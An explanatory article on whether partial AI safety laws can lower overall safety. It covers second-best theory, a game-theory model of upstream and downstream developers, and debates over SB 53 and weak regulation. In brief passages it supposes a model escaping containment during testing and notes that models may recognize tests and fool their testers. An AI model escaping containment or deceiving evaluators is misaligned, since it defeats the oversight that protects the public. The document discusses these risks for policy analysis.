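# Can partial AI safety requirements reduce overall safety when other safeguards are weak?

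## What a partial requirement is and how it could lower safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) cannot fully predict how their models will behave, and governments have begun to write laws that make them take precautions, such as testing a model before release, reporting accidents and guarding the model against theft. A legislature seldom adopts every precaution at once, and may pass a law on testing years before it agrees on security or on who pays when something goes wrong. Some researchers argue that a single requirement can leave people less safe than no requirement at all when other safeguards are weak, contrary to the common assumption that even a limited law makes the public at least a little safer.

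Suppose a country passes a law requiring companies to test whether a large AI model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon before they release it. The law has no rules on where the company runs the tests, who may take part, or whether the test machines are connected to the internet. To find out what the model can do at its worst, engineers switch off its refusals, give it hacking tools and push it to try hard. They may learn that the model is dangerous and hold it back, as lawmakers wanted. But during the test, the model is running in its most dangerous form on a machine that nobody was required to secure.

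The duty to test is a safety requirement, meaning a legal duty on an AI company to do something meant to reduce harm. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm, whether a law, a company practice or a technical measure, so a company that tests its models voluntarily has a safeguard without a requirement. The invented law leaves out at least two relevant safeguards, containment and access controls. Containment keeps a model under test from affecting systems outside the test. Access controls limit who may use a model or some of its capabilities.

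### Three ways to be partial

A partial requirement covers only some safeguards, some companies or some stages of development. The invented law is partial on all three counts.

It covers testing and leaves out containment, so it is partial in its safeguards.

It is also partial in the companies it covers, because it binds only the company that releases the large model. Usually a general-purpose developer builds a broad model and a downstream developer adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) warn that placing duties only on general-purpose developers risks giving a "free pass" to downstream firms with harmful products. If only downstream firms have duties, the rules may burden small companies and miss the large ones that steer the technology. Laufer and colleagues note that legislators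 have drawn the line using different measures. The EU AI Act uses a count of computing operations, while SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law, used the amount of money a company had invested.

The last gap is timing. A company only has to comply with the law by the time it releases a model, so it may use a powerful model internally for months before then. The law also does not require anyone to monitor the model after release, when customers find uses that no tester thought of.

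### What to compare the rule with

Overall safety is the inverse of expected harm, which is the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all the companies and uses affected. A rule can make one company's model safer while harm grows at another, so we need the total to tell whether the public has gained.

A requirement backfires if it leaves expected harm higher than it would have been without the requirement. A rule can fail badly without backfiring. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) counts a rule as a regulatory failure if it misses its stated objectives or produces net social harm. A rule that misses its objectives has done too little, which need not raise expected harm. A rule that produces net social harm need not have backfired either, since the harm could consist of lost innovation or higher prices while safety improves.

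Suppose, using made-up figures, that without the law a country expects AI models to do $100 million of harm a year. The law's tests catch faults that would have done $20 million of that harm, and companies fix them. But each year there is also a 2% chance that a model escapes during testing and does $600 million of damage, which adds $12 million of expected harm. The expected total is then $92 million, so the law still reduces harm, though by less than its sponsors promised. If the chance of an escape were 5%, testing would add $30 million instead, and the law would backfire by raising the total to $110 million.

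Suppose also that parliament could have passed a package, a set of requirements adopted together because each works better with the others. With tests, containment, access controls and liability all in force, harm would fall to $60 million. There are now three baselines on the table, and people who argue about AI laws slide from one to another:

- no rule, at $100 million;
- the partial rule, at $92 million in the milder case and $110 million in the worse one;
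- the full package, at $60 million.

A critic who compares the $92 million law with the $60 million package has shown that the law misses an opportunity, not that it is dangerous. A supporter makes the opposite mistake if she cites the package's $40 million saving to defend a law that saves $8 million. Once the partial rule is in force, it also becomes a baseline, because parliament must then decide whether to add to it, leave it alone or repeal it.

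The no-rule baseline is the hardest to determine. The Mercatus Center's *Baselines*, a short guide to analyzing US federal regulations, defines it as a realistic portrayal of the world without the regulation, backed by sound evidence. For AI, this includes the safeguards that would exist anyway. Some companies would test their models without a legal requirement, and victims could still sue. A law that requires only what companies already do changes very little. The baseline may even include a better law, if parliament would have passed one the following year.

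The figures also show why the order of adoption matters. When mandatory tests are under way on open machines, containment is worth close to $12 million a year even in the milder case, but it is worth almost nothing when there are no tests to contain. Tests and containment are therefore complements, meaning that each does more good when the other is present. Safeguards are substitutes if each does less good when the other is present, as when a second laboratory repeats a test that the first has already run well.

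It is not always obvious whether two safeguards are substitutes or complements. Economists generally regarded safety standards, which apply before an accident, and liability, which makes the injurer pay afterwards, as substitutes. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that under uncertainty, liability for negligence is inefficient on its own, and that adding a standard can correct this. The efficient standard is then lower than it would be if the standard were used alone. A later article, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, finds that the best policy may also combine the two when compensation cannot make the victim whole, as with death or serious injury. Both results favour a combination over liability alone, but they do not show how well a standard works without liability. A standard alone could still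 be much better than nothing.

### Direct and indirect effects

The effect of a requirement on safety has two parts:

change in expected harm = direct effect + indirect effects

The direct effect is what the rule does if everyone else behaves as before. In the invented country, tests prevent $20 million of harm, so the direct effect enters the sum as minus 20. The indirect effects are everything else that changes because the rule exists. A requirement backfires when its harmful indirect effects outweigh its direct effect and any helpful indirect effects. Five harmful indirect effects recur in the debate over AI.

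1. Other companies cut their own effort, because the law now makes somebody else in the chain do the work (the one indirect effect in the game-theoretic model by Laufer and colleagues).
2. Risk compensation sets in: people or companies respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, which offsets part or all of it.
3. False assurance takes hold, when a test, report or certificate leads people to relax other precautions more than the evidence warrants.
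4. The measure itself causes harm, as when a model escapes from the machine on which its developer is testing it.
5. The new law displaces other law, either through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal liability if it meets stated conditions, or through pre-emption, by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

False assurance differs from risk compensation in that it requires a mistaken belief. A driver who goes faster after getting better brakes is compensating for risk, but may judge the brakes correctly and simply prefer speed to the extra safety. A hospital is falsely assured if it buys a certified model and drops its own checks without realizing that the certificate covered a different use. Risk compensation, as defined here, can at most cancel a safety gain, so by itself it can't raise expected harm above the level without the rule. False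 assurance can, because the hospital may have dropped checks that prevented more harm than the certification does.

The size of a requirement's direct safety benefit matters as much as its side effects. A test that catches serious faults can reduce expected harm overall even if it leads to considerable carelessness elsewhere. But if a test catches nothing, any harmful side effect, however small, raises expected harm above the level with no rule unless some other benefit offsets it. Companies can cause this by how they respond to a rule. Carvão and colleagues note that overregulation may lead firms to move to less regulated places or to design around the rules in ways that preserve the risk and make it harder to see.

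Indirect effects can also improve safety. A company that must run safety tests may hire people who find other faults, and a published result may shame a competitor into doing better. So to show that a requirement lowers overall safety, a critic has to show that its harmful effects outweigh all its helpful ones, not just that one harmful effect is plausible.

### The theorem of the second best

The idea that a partial improvement can make matters worse is much older than the debate over AI. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave it its best-known form in 1956. Economists had a list of conditions which, if met everywhere, would lead to a Pareto optimum, a state in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".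 Before their article, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), conventional wisdom favoured "piecemeal policy", which meant meeting the conditions in some places even if they did not hold elsewhere.

Suranovic's *The Theory of the Second-Best*, a textbook page on trade policy, illustrates the theorem with a monopoly, a single seller who charges more than cost. Suppose this monopoly also pollutes. The first unit sells for about $100, and the price falls by $1 for every further unit sold. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $50 of damage to the neighbours. The best outcome requires both competition, which brings the price down to cost, and a charge that makes the producer pay for the damage. Net value is what the goods are worth to buyers, minus production costs and damage. For Q units, it is 30Q − Q²/2.

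| Conditions in force | Units made | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | $400 |
| Competition only | 80 | −$800 |
| Pollution charge only | 15 | $337.50 |
| Both | 30 | $450 |

With neither condition in force, the monopolist makes 40 units, not far from the ideal 30, because it limits output to keep prices high, which also limits pollution. Competition alone removes that limit and doubles the output. The charge alone, applied to a monopoly, cuts output too far. Either reform alone leaves the country worse off than neither, though competition alone does far more damage. Both reforms together give the best result.

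In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens (2019) separates the mathematics of the proof, which does not depend on factories or prices, from its economic interpretation. Someone chooses n variables to make a quantity F as large as possible, within a limit G on the allowed combinations. At the best point, for every pair of variables, the rate at which one can be traded for the other without changing F equals the rate at which the limit allows the trade. In symbols, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the rates at which F and G change with variable i. If one pair cannot meet this condition, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ with k different from 1, solving the problem again introduces a correction factor into the conditions for all the other pairs. This factor is generally not 1, so the old conditions no longer mark the best point.

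The exception is separability, which roughly means that neither the value nor the cost of each variable depends on the levels of the others. Wiens reports that economists regard this as a special case in an economy with thousands of goods. Although testing and containment are clearly not separable, separability may be less rare among AI safeguards. For example, a duty to label synthetic video and a duty to test whether a model can help with biological weapons address different harms, so the value of one hardly depends on the other.

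The same logic applies to the invented law in the worse case, where the chance of an escape is 5%. Suppose the law requires four rounds of tests, which prevent $9 million, $6 million, $4 million and $1 million of harm respectively. Each round also adds $7.5 million of expected damage from an escape. With good containment, that damage would almost vanish and all four rounds would be worth running. Without it, four rounds raise expected harm by $10 million, while one round lowers it by $1.5 million. If parliament cannot get containment, it should therefore require just one round, which is better than requiring all four or passing no law.

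Lipsey and Lancaster proved that partial measures can do harm, not that they usually do. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey restates the result that when first-best conditions fail in at least one other market, meeting them in one market may raise or lower welfare, with no general presumption about which. The proof does not estimate how often harm occurs, and the table above shows a backfire only because of the numbers in it. Suranovic draws a hopeful lesson from the same result. A policy that would do damage in a perfect economy can raise welfare in a flawed one if the government aims it well at the flaw.

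The theorem also doesn't show that an imperfect world should stay as far from the ideal as it is. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the result concerns ratios between quantities that trade off against one another, and doesn't apply where each good adds separately to the total. If people describe outcomes by the things they value for their own sake, and more of each is always better, he thinks it plausible that the best achievable state is the one closest to the ideal. Here, people value less harm, and safeguards are a means to it, so adding a safeguard may not be an improvement even though reducing harm always is.

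Some economists think the theorem has little practical use. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a Cato Journal article, argues that it may serve for blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of public issues. Lipsey reads the theorem more narrowly than his critics do. He calls it a purely negative result, a warning against using the rules of a perfect world to guide one change at a time. He rejects the inference that governments should do nothing until they have worked out the best arrangement for the whole economy, and writes that if he believed it, he would never have given policy advice.

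Lipsey and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng disagree about what a government should do when it cannot tell how flaws elsewhere affect a market. Ng argued that it should keep to the first-best rule in that market, because a blind departure risks losing more than it could gain. Lipsey answers that Ng's proof works only if the economy starts from the first-best position, which real economies do not. He argues that from a realistic starting point the same reasoning favours no change, since a small step in an unknown direction has a negative expected value. Both arguments assume that the policymaker cannot tell in which direction the missing conditions change a policy's effect. But the parliament in the invented country can find out whether the test machines are connected to the internet, and if they are, it knows in which direction the gap in its law affects safety.

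## The case that a weak or misplaced rule is worse than none

The most precise argument that a partial AI rule can do harm comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Laufer and colleagues released their game-theory model as a preprint in March 2025, revised it that June, and published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in July 2026. Yildirim (2026) covered it that month for the technology site Gizmodo in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*.

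In the model, a rule can make a product less safe than it would be with no rule, because another company, which the rule doesn't cover, cuts back its own safety work. This can happen even though the regulator always enforces the rule, the company under it always obeys, and nobody is mistaken about how safe the product is.

Laufer explains the idea with restaurants in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article he wrote for Fast Company Middle East after the PNAS publication. If a law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own quality controls because they know the restaurants will inspect the food anyway. In AI, the supplier is the developer of a general-purpose model, and the restaurant is a downstream developer, such as a firm that turns the model into software for summarizing doctors' notes.

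### How the model works

The model has one general-purpose developer and one downstream developer, who act in a fixed order.

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for each company. A floor of zero means no rule.
2. The general-purpose developer builds the model and brings it to some level of safety, or walks away.
3. The downstream developer sees that level and either raises it further or walks away. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.
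4. The finished product goes on sale, and the two companies share the revenue.

Call the general-purpose developer's safety level a and the final level s. The downstream developer has then added s − a. The general-purpose developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the downstream developer receives the rest, so their profits are:

- general-purpose developer: δrs − c₀a²
- downstream developer: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − a)²

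Here r is how much customers will pay for each extra unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work at each company. The costs are quadratic, so twice as much work costs four times as much. This fits the common experience that a company fixes the easy faults first and finds each further improvement harder.

One solves such a game by starting with the last move. The downstream developer picks the option with the highest payoff, given what it has received. The general-purpose developer can predict that choice and sets its own level accordingly.

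### A worked example

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, the companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, the downstream developer gains 0.5 in revenue from each unit of safety it adds. The cost of adding more keeps rising, so it stops after adding 0.25, whatever level it started from. The general-purpose developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

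Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream developer to bring the product to at least 0.49. The companies already reach 0.50, but the rule makes it profitable for the general-purpose developer to cut its own level from 0.25 to 0.23. Without the rule, the downstream developer would still add 0.25 after this cut, and final safety would fall by 0.02. Under the rule, it has to add 0.26 to reach the floor, so final safety falls by only 0.01. The general-purpose developer therefore loses 0.005 in revenue and saves almost 0.01 in costs.

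Because the floor keeps final safety at 0.49, further cuts no longer reduce revenue, so the general-purpose developer cuts its safety work to zero. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The downstream developer must do all the safety work itself, which costs 0.2401. Its revenue is 0.245, so it makes a profit of 0.0049, which is still better than the zero it would make by walking away. Final safety is 0.49, 2% lower than without the rule.

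Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A general-purpose developer that does no safety work earns half the value of the floor, and it prefers this to its old profit of 0.1875 only if the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.50 or more cannot leave the product's safety below 0.50. Between these limits, final safety drops to the floor itself, so the largest loss comes just above 0.375, where safety falls by almost a quarter.

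| Floor on the downstream developer | General-purpose developer's level | Downstream developer adds | Final safety | General-purpose developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
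| 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |

The last two rows show that a strict floor raises safety even if it binds only the downstream developer. The general-purpose developer then does just enough to keep its partner in the deal, and takes all the profit. This works up to a floor of 2. Above that, the two companies cannot both break even, so nobody makes the product. Floors that backfire occupy only a sixteenth of the workable range. Unfortunately, they lie just below what companies already do, where a cautious legislature might well set a new standard.

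In the March 2025 preprint, Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor of 0.49 also backfires when the two companies can renegotiate their revenue split after learning the rule. They assume that the companies choose the split with the highest combined profit. The general-purpose developer's share then rises from 50% to almost 88%, and that developer invests 0.245, hardly less than before. Final safety is again 0.49, but the downstream developer's profit is zero. Safety therefore falls whether or not the split is fixed, but the complete withdrawal in the table requires a fixed split.

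### Why the result is general

Theorem 3.1 in the March preprint shows that, within the model, there is always a floor on the downstream developer that lowers final safety despite being set below the level that the companies reach on their own. This holds for any positive values of the costs and of the price that customers put on safety, and for any split that gives both companies some revenue, so the result does not depend on the numbers in a single example.

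The proof first rules out floors at or above the unregulated level, which cannot backfire because the downstream developer has to meet them. With a lower floor, any outcome that ends above the floor was already available before the rule, and the general-purpose developer had rejected it for something better. So if it changes its plans, it must be for an outcome that ends exactly at the floor. Among those outcomes, it prefers the one in which it does the least work without driving the downstream developer away.

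Suppose the regulator sets the floor slightly below the unregulated level of safety. If the general-purpose developer lets safety fall to the floor, it loses a little revenue but can shift much more of the safety work onto the downstream developer. Without a floor, the downstream developer stops where its profit is highest, but with one it will continue until its profit is gone. If the floor is close enough to the unregulated level, the general-purpose developer always saves more than it loses in revenue.

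The size of the effect depends heavily on how the companies share the revenue. With r, c₀ and c₁ still at 1, unregulated safety is 0.50 for any split, but the range of harmful floors widens as the general-purpose developer's share grows.

| General-purpose developer's share of revenue | Floors that backfire | Largest loss of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 to 0.50 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.375 to 0.50 | 25% |
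| 80% | 0.30 to 0.50 | 39% |

A large share gives the general-purpose developer a reason to do much of the safety work without a rule, so it has more to withdraw when a rule arrives. The cost of downstream work matters for the same reason. Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that a downstream company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model, which suggests that downstream safety work may be expensive. If that work costs ten times as much as in the example and the split is equal, unregulated safety is 0.275 and floors from about 0.16 upwards backfire, with a maximum loss of about 42%.

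Theorem 3.1 concerns safety alone. Both preprints also let the companies invest in a second quality, performance, which costs money and attracts customers too, but the March version showed backfiring in that fuller game only through examples and simulations. In the revision of June 2025, which also drops the bargaining step from the order of play, Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the downstream developer backfires whenever safety work and performance work do not get too much in each other's way. The exact condition, for each company, is that

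c_ps < min(√(c_pp × c_ss), c_pp × r_s/r_p, c_ss × r_p/r_s)

Here c_pp and c_ss are the costs of performance and safety, r_p and r_s are what customers pay for them, and c_ps is the extra cost of working on both at once. For example, if all the other quantities are 1, c_ps must be below 1. The condition ensures that both companies would put some effort into both safety and performance without a rule. It always holds when the costs of safety and performance are unrelated, or when work on one makes the other cheaper.

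The June text places the harmful floor just below the general-purpose developer's own safety level. In the example above, that floor would be just under 0.25 and would change nobody's behaviour, so "own" is apparently a misprint for the final safety level.

The main claim was also reworded. The March abstract warns about weak rules imposed "only" on downstream developers, while the June abstract and a later one for the NeurIPS conference say "predominantly", because rules on both companies can also backfire if the general-purpose developer's floor is very low. In the example, floors of 0.1 on the general-purpose developer and 0.45 on the downstream developer reduce final safety from 0.50 to 0.45. Yildirim's account of the PNAS article and Laufer's own give the same two main findings as the preprints, that weak downstream rules can backfire and that suitable rules on both companies can benefit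 everyone.

### Floors on both companies

The second finding is that requirements on both developers can raise both safety and profits. In the example with an equal split, if the regulator requires the general-purpose developer to reach 0.5 and the downstream developer to bring the product to 1, each company contributes 0.5. Each spends 0.25 and receives 0.5, half of the total revenue of 1. Final safety doubles from 0.50 to 1, and each company's profit rises by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.25.

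Both companies gain from the law, but they could not have got the same result by promising each other to contribute 0.5 each. Once the general-purpose developer had contributed its share, the downstream developer would earn more by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25, for a profit of 0.3125. The general-purpose developer can foresee this, so it would not contribute 0.5 in the first place. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. The law acts as a commitment device by making the promises binding.

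Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies some revenue, a small enough increase in both floors above the unregulated levels makes both companies richer and the product safer. They suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. A company that calls for rules on the whole industry may want a guarantee that its partners will do their share.

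The choice of which company must meet a safety floor affects profits as well as safety. A floor of 0.5 on the general-purpose developer alone raises final safety to 0.75, because the downstream developer still adds its usual 0.25. But the general-purpose developer's profit falls to 0.125, while the downstream developer's rises to 0.3125. A floor of 1 on the downstream developer alone produces the same final safety as the pair of floors, but it leaves that company with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of business. The case for covering both companies therefore rests partly on who pays and whether they can afford it.

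Under the same formulas, a much more modest law can prevent the backfire. If the general-purpose developer must meet a floor of 0.25, the level it already provides, it can't cut back, and a weak floor on the downstream developer becomes harmless. With an upstream floor of 0.2, only downstream floors between 0.455 and 0.50 still backfire. A legislature that can't agree on strict standards could therefore avoid this harm by holding the general-purpose developer to its existing practice, although that would not raise safety by itself.

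### How far the result reaches

The theorem shows that harmful floors exist in the model, but it doesn't show that real laws contain them. Laufer and colleagues consider it prohibitive to measure the effect of each possible rule in the real world, so they offer a formal model. They solved the game for 105,651 combinations of floors and found one region where the floors backfire and another where both companies gain. These results describe one invented market. They don't show how many AI laws fall into either region, because nobody knows where actual companies and laws would fall. Laufer acknowledges this in Fast Company Middle East, writing that the model is "not a measure of any existing law". The model also leaves open whether governments should use audits, taxes, liability or some other instrument.

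In the model, a weak floor does harm only if it is below what companies already do but close enough to it to be worth exploiting. A weak floor on the general-purpose developer alone never backfires, and a very low floor on the downstream developer has no effect. Gizmodo's headline, that weak regulation is worse than none, leaves out most of these conditions.

Whether a floor is in that range can change over time. In the original example, a floor of 0.80 on the downstream developer alone raises safety from 0.50 to 0.80. If customers later become more careful and will pay twice as much for each unit of safety, the companies would reach 1.00 without a rule. With the floor still in force, the general-purpose developer does better by investing nothing, so safety stays at 0.80 and the floor has become harmful. Regulators would have to revise such a standard as industry practice improves, or impose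 a duty on the general-purpose developer as well.

The same floor may also be strong in one field and weak in another. In one example from the March preprint, a general-purpose developer supplies three downstream developers, each in a different field and each required to meet a floor of 1.2. Safety falls in two of the three fields, and total safety across all three falls too. When the general-purpose developer must also meet a floor of 0.8, no field ends up worse off than without regulation.

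For a weak rule to backfire, the market must also already reward safety. If customers pay only for performance, companies do no safety work without a rule, and Laufer and colleagues note that a floor cannot push safety below zero. A hospital that buys software for clinical notes wants it to be accurate and will probably pay for accuracy. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help strangers make a biological weapon, because most of the benefit goes to others. Where customers pay little for a safeguard, companies do little voluntary work that a weak rule could displace. If customers in the example paid a tenth as much for safety, the companies would reach 0.05 without a rule, and the worst possible loss would be 0.0125 instead of 0.125.

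So the model supports the warning best for faults that customers notice and pay to avoid. It gives much less reason to fear a partial rule when the harm falls on outsiders, which is the main concern behind many AI safety laws. But companies may guard against such harm for other reasons, such as reputation or fear of lawsuits, and a rule could weaken those efforts too.

The model doesn't include lawsuits. If courts could make the general-purpose developer pay for injuries traced to its carelessness, it would have a reason to keep up its safety work even when the downstream developer had to make up any shortfall. Liability could reduce the problem, though how much would depend on whether victims could prove where a fault began.

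At least one of the model's other simplifications, perfect enforcement, understates the danger. Suppose instead that the regulator enforces the 0.49 floor only half the time, and that the downstream developer learns whether it will be enforced before deciding how much to invest. By the same formulas, the general-purpose developer then halves its safety level to 0.125. Final safety is 0.49 when the regulator enforces the floor and 0.375 when it doesn't, an average of about 0.43. The floor now lowers safety by over 13%, compared with 2% under perfect enforcement, because the general-purpose developer cuts back expecting the downstream developer to fill the gap, and the downstream developer sometimes doesn't.

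The model also represents safety as a single number, and the downstream developer can always make up for what the general-purpose developer leaves out if it spends enough. In practice, one company often cannot do the safety work that another has skipped. If an AI model has learned dangerous chemistry from its training data, a small firm that adapts it may have no means of removing the knowledge. The general-purpose developer then has to do the work itself if it wants to make a sale. The downstream developer in the game can also only add safety, but Laufer and colleagues mention evidence that adapting an AI model for better performance can undo safety work already in it.

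Competition among developers is another open question. If several general-purpose developers sell similar models and one stops doing safety work, its customers must spend more on compliance and may switch to a rival. That would limit the free-riding. The June preprint models only one general-purpose developer and mostly one downstream developer, and it leaves the effects of competition among either type of developer to future research.

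Finally, the model leaves out catastrophes that could hurt people who neither made nor bought the product. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article by UChicago News, describes a 2026 working paper on this risk by the political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, companies race to build a system as capable as a human across many tasks, and a disaster caused by one company affects all the others, including those that stayed out of the race. A company may therefore keep racing even if it expects the prize to have negative value, because staying out would not protect it. In such a market, safety without regulation could be far too low, and a modest loss of voluntary safety effort would have different consequences than it does for faulty office software.

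### From the same warning to fewer mandates

Some critics of regulation also warn that a safety rule can make companies do less, but they draw the opposite conclusion about what governments should do. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* to a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI models on government orders. He fears that regulation creates a "lowest common denominator regulatory standard that everyone just tries to meet". Companies would then aim for the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer than one another, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety".

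Laufer's general-purpose developer cuts back on safety because the law makes someone else do the work, whereas Thierer worries about the company that has the duty itself. In Laufer's model, such a company does not drop to the minimum the law sets for it if it was already doing more, because customers still pay for the extra safety. Thierer's effect occurs only if the official standard also weakens the reward for exceeding it. For example, customers might stop comparing products once they all meet the standard, or executives might decide that compliance protects them enough from criticism. If customers treat compliance as proof of more safety than the standard provides, the problem is false assurance.

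His argument also depends on how high the floor is. Suppose a company would reach a safety level of 0.50 without a rule, and customers pay nothing for safety above a standard once one exists. A floor of 0.40 would lower the company's safety by a fifth, while a floor of 0.60 would raise it by a fifth, as long as the company stayed in business. The false baseline is harmful when it is low, so the argument by itself supports a higher standard as much as it supports having no standard.

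The claim that low standards breed complacency supports fewer mandates only if there is also a reason to reject high standards. The Reason article argues that high standards hold back useful technology, using commercial drones as its example. It blames the lack of an American drone industry on years of approvals and paperwork in pursuit of a gold standard of safety, and says looser rules helped China take over the market. Thierer adds that drones deliver blood to remote villages in Africa but aren't allowed to in the United States. He also points out that American law doesn't bind Chinese AI developers, so strict rules could put American companies at a disadvantage.

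The drone example is about lost innovation, and perhaps about lives that faster deliveries could have saved. It does not show that strict rules made drones more dangerous. The Reason article also gives no case of a company that did better before an official minimum existed and then dropped to it. Its claim about a false baseline is therefore a plausible prediction, but the article offers no evidence for it. Laufer and his co-authors prove their mechanism mathematically, but they also lack a measured case from the AI industry.

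They conclude that rules should be stronger and better placed. Whether that is realistic depends on what legislators can know and agree on. If legislators regulate only downstream developers, they must set a floor above current practice, which companies know far better than legislators do, and then keep raising it to stay out of the harmful range. A sceptic who doubts that any legislature can manage this would have good reason to oppose a rule that binds only downstream developers. The same doubt is a weaker objection to a duty on general-purpose developers, because in Laufer's model a floor that only holds them to their current practice is enough to prevent the loss.

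## The case for partial steps and the case for a full package

A legislature that doesn't know how carefully AI companies work could start by requiring them to disclose this. People who favour partial steps value rules on testing, reporting and whistleblowers largely because they produce the knowledge and government offices that stricter rules will need. People who favour a full package reply that disclosure leaves the main dangers in place and uses up political attention. Some of those who most want to ban advanced AI also support modest laws, so how worried people are about AI doesn't determine which side they take.

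### Partial steps

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is a typical partial step. It requires developers of the most capable models (frontier models) to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed the bill. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that California and New York law already required developers to publish such frameworks and summaries of their tests. It then asked for more, including regular reports on a developer's overall risk and outside evaluators. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that transparency laws were not enough. At least one backer of SB 53 therefore soon treated it as a base for stronger demands, though those demands were still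 far from becoming law.

The argument for policies that generate evidence is that the legislature doesn't know enough to choose how strict a standard should be. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a floor just below current practice can backfire. A requirement to publish test results and safety plans would show the legislature what current practice is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar approach. It bases its principles on the available research and an ethos of "trust but verify", and does not back any particular bill.

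How much a legislature learns this way depends on who produces the evidence. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) objects that SB 53 and the EU AI Act rest mainly on self-assessment. The company runs the evaluation, chooses the method, decides what counts as harmful behaviour and publishes the result. No third party has to confirm it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, write one document to comply with the law and follow another.

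In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) gives the most detailed assessment of partial steps, though he would much prefer an international agreement against building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can prove it safe. He judges each measure by whether it makes human extinction less likely, so he gives little weight to faulty products or fraud. He uses "weak" to mean light-touch rules that a legislature might pass soon, whereas Laufer and colleagues use it to mean a low safety floor.

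| Measure | How it could help | Dickens's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Slow development abroad and ease competitive pressure | They do nothing about rivalry among American companies |
| A public standards body | Spreads good practice and settles who would oversee companies later | None |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Show governments and the public what models can do, and could later trigger a shutdown | Models increasingly recognize tests, and companies may optimize for them |
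| Published safety frameworks | Open companies' plans to outside pressure | Most frontier companies publish them already, and a duty to follow them may lead companies to write empty ones |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Needed if governments later restrict training | It is unclear what notice achieves alone |
| Whistleblower protection | Brings dangerous conduct inside companies to light | The effect on extinction risk seems small |
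| Incident reporting | Alerts politicians and the public | It relies on luck, because a serious incident may never happen, go unnoticed or come too late |
| Security against model theft | Stops rivals and criminals from copying models | Rules that worked would be too strict to count as weak, and the best thieves could still get through |

Dickens thinks export controls and whistleblower protection have benefits and almost no downside. One reader of his review disagrees about export controls, arguing that they make countries less willing to cooperate on AI, and that a worldwide ban would need that cooperation.

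Most of the benefits in the table depend on later action. A test result can trigger a shutdown only if another law provides for one, and a whistleblower's warning reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Dickens hopes that modest laws will also make politicians more willing to pass strong ones, but he found the evidence for this inconclusive. He expects the direct effects of modest laws to be small. Safety tests have some chance of catching a catastrophic fault, but he thinks an AI that could kill everyone could also fool its testers.

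Dickens sees lost time as the main drawback of campaigning for weak rules. Campaigners who spend a year on one can't spend that year on a strong rule, and they may not have many years. How much this matters depends on the situation. His public support for SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act takes nothing away from a stronger bill, because neither law was competing with one. An organization that spends most of its time on strong measures can endorse a weak bill and lose little, apart from some risk of confusing its audience.

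The argument from opportunity cost also uses the third baseline, the full package. It is a reason for campaigners to work on something else, but not for a legislator to vote against the weak bill. Dickens treats these decisions separately. He is glad when weak rules pass, but he thinks strong ones are "a lot better" and would put extra effort into them. He calls his arguments for that priority far from definitive.

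Only a few of the drawbacks Dickens lists could make a weak rule worse than no rule. Politicians might decide that they have dealt with AI and lose interest in regulating it further. Companies might also abandon better rules of their own, and this kind of loss produces the result in Laufer's model. Dickens doubts that the loss would be large, because he does not expect companies to do the right thing unprompted.

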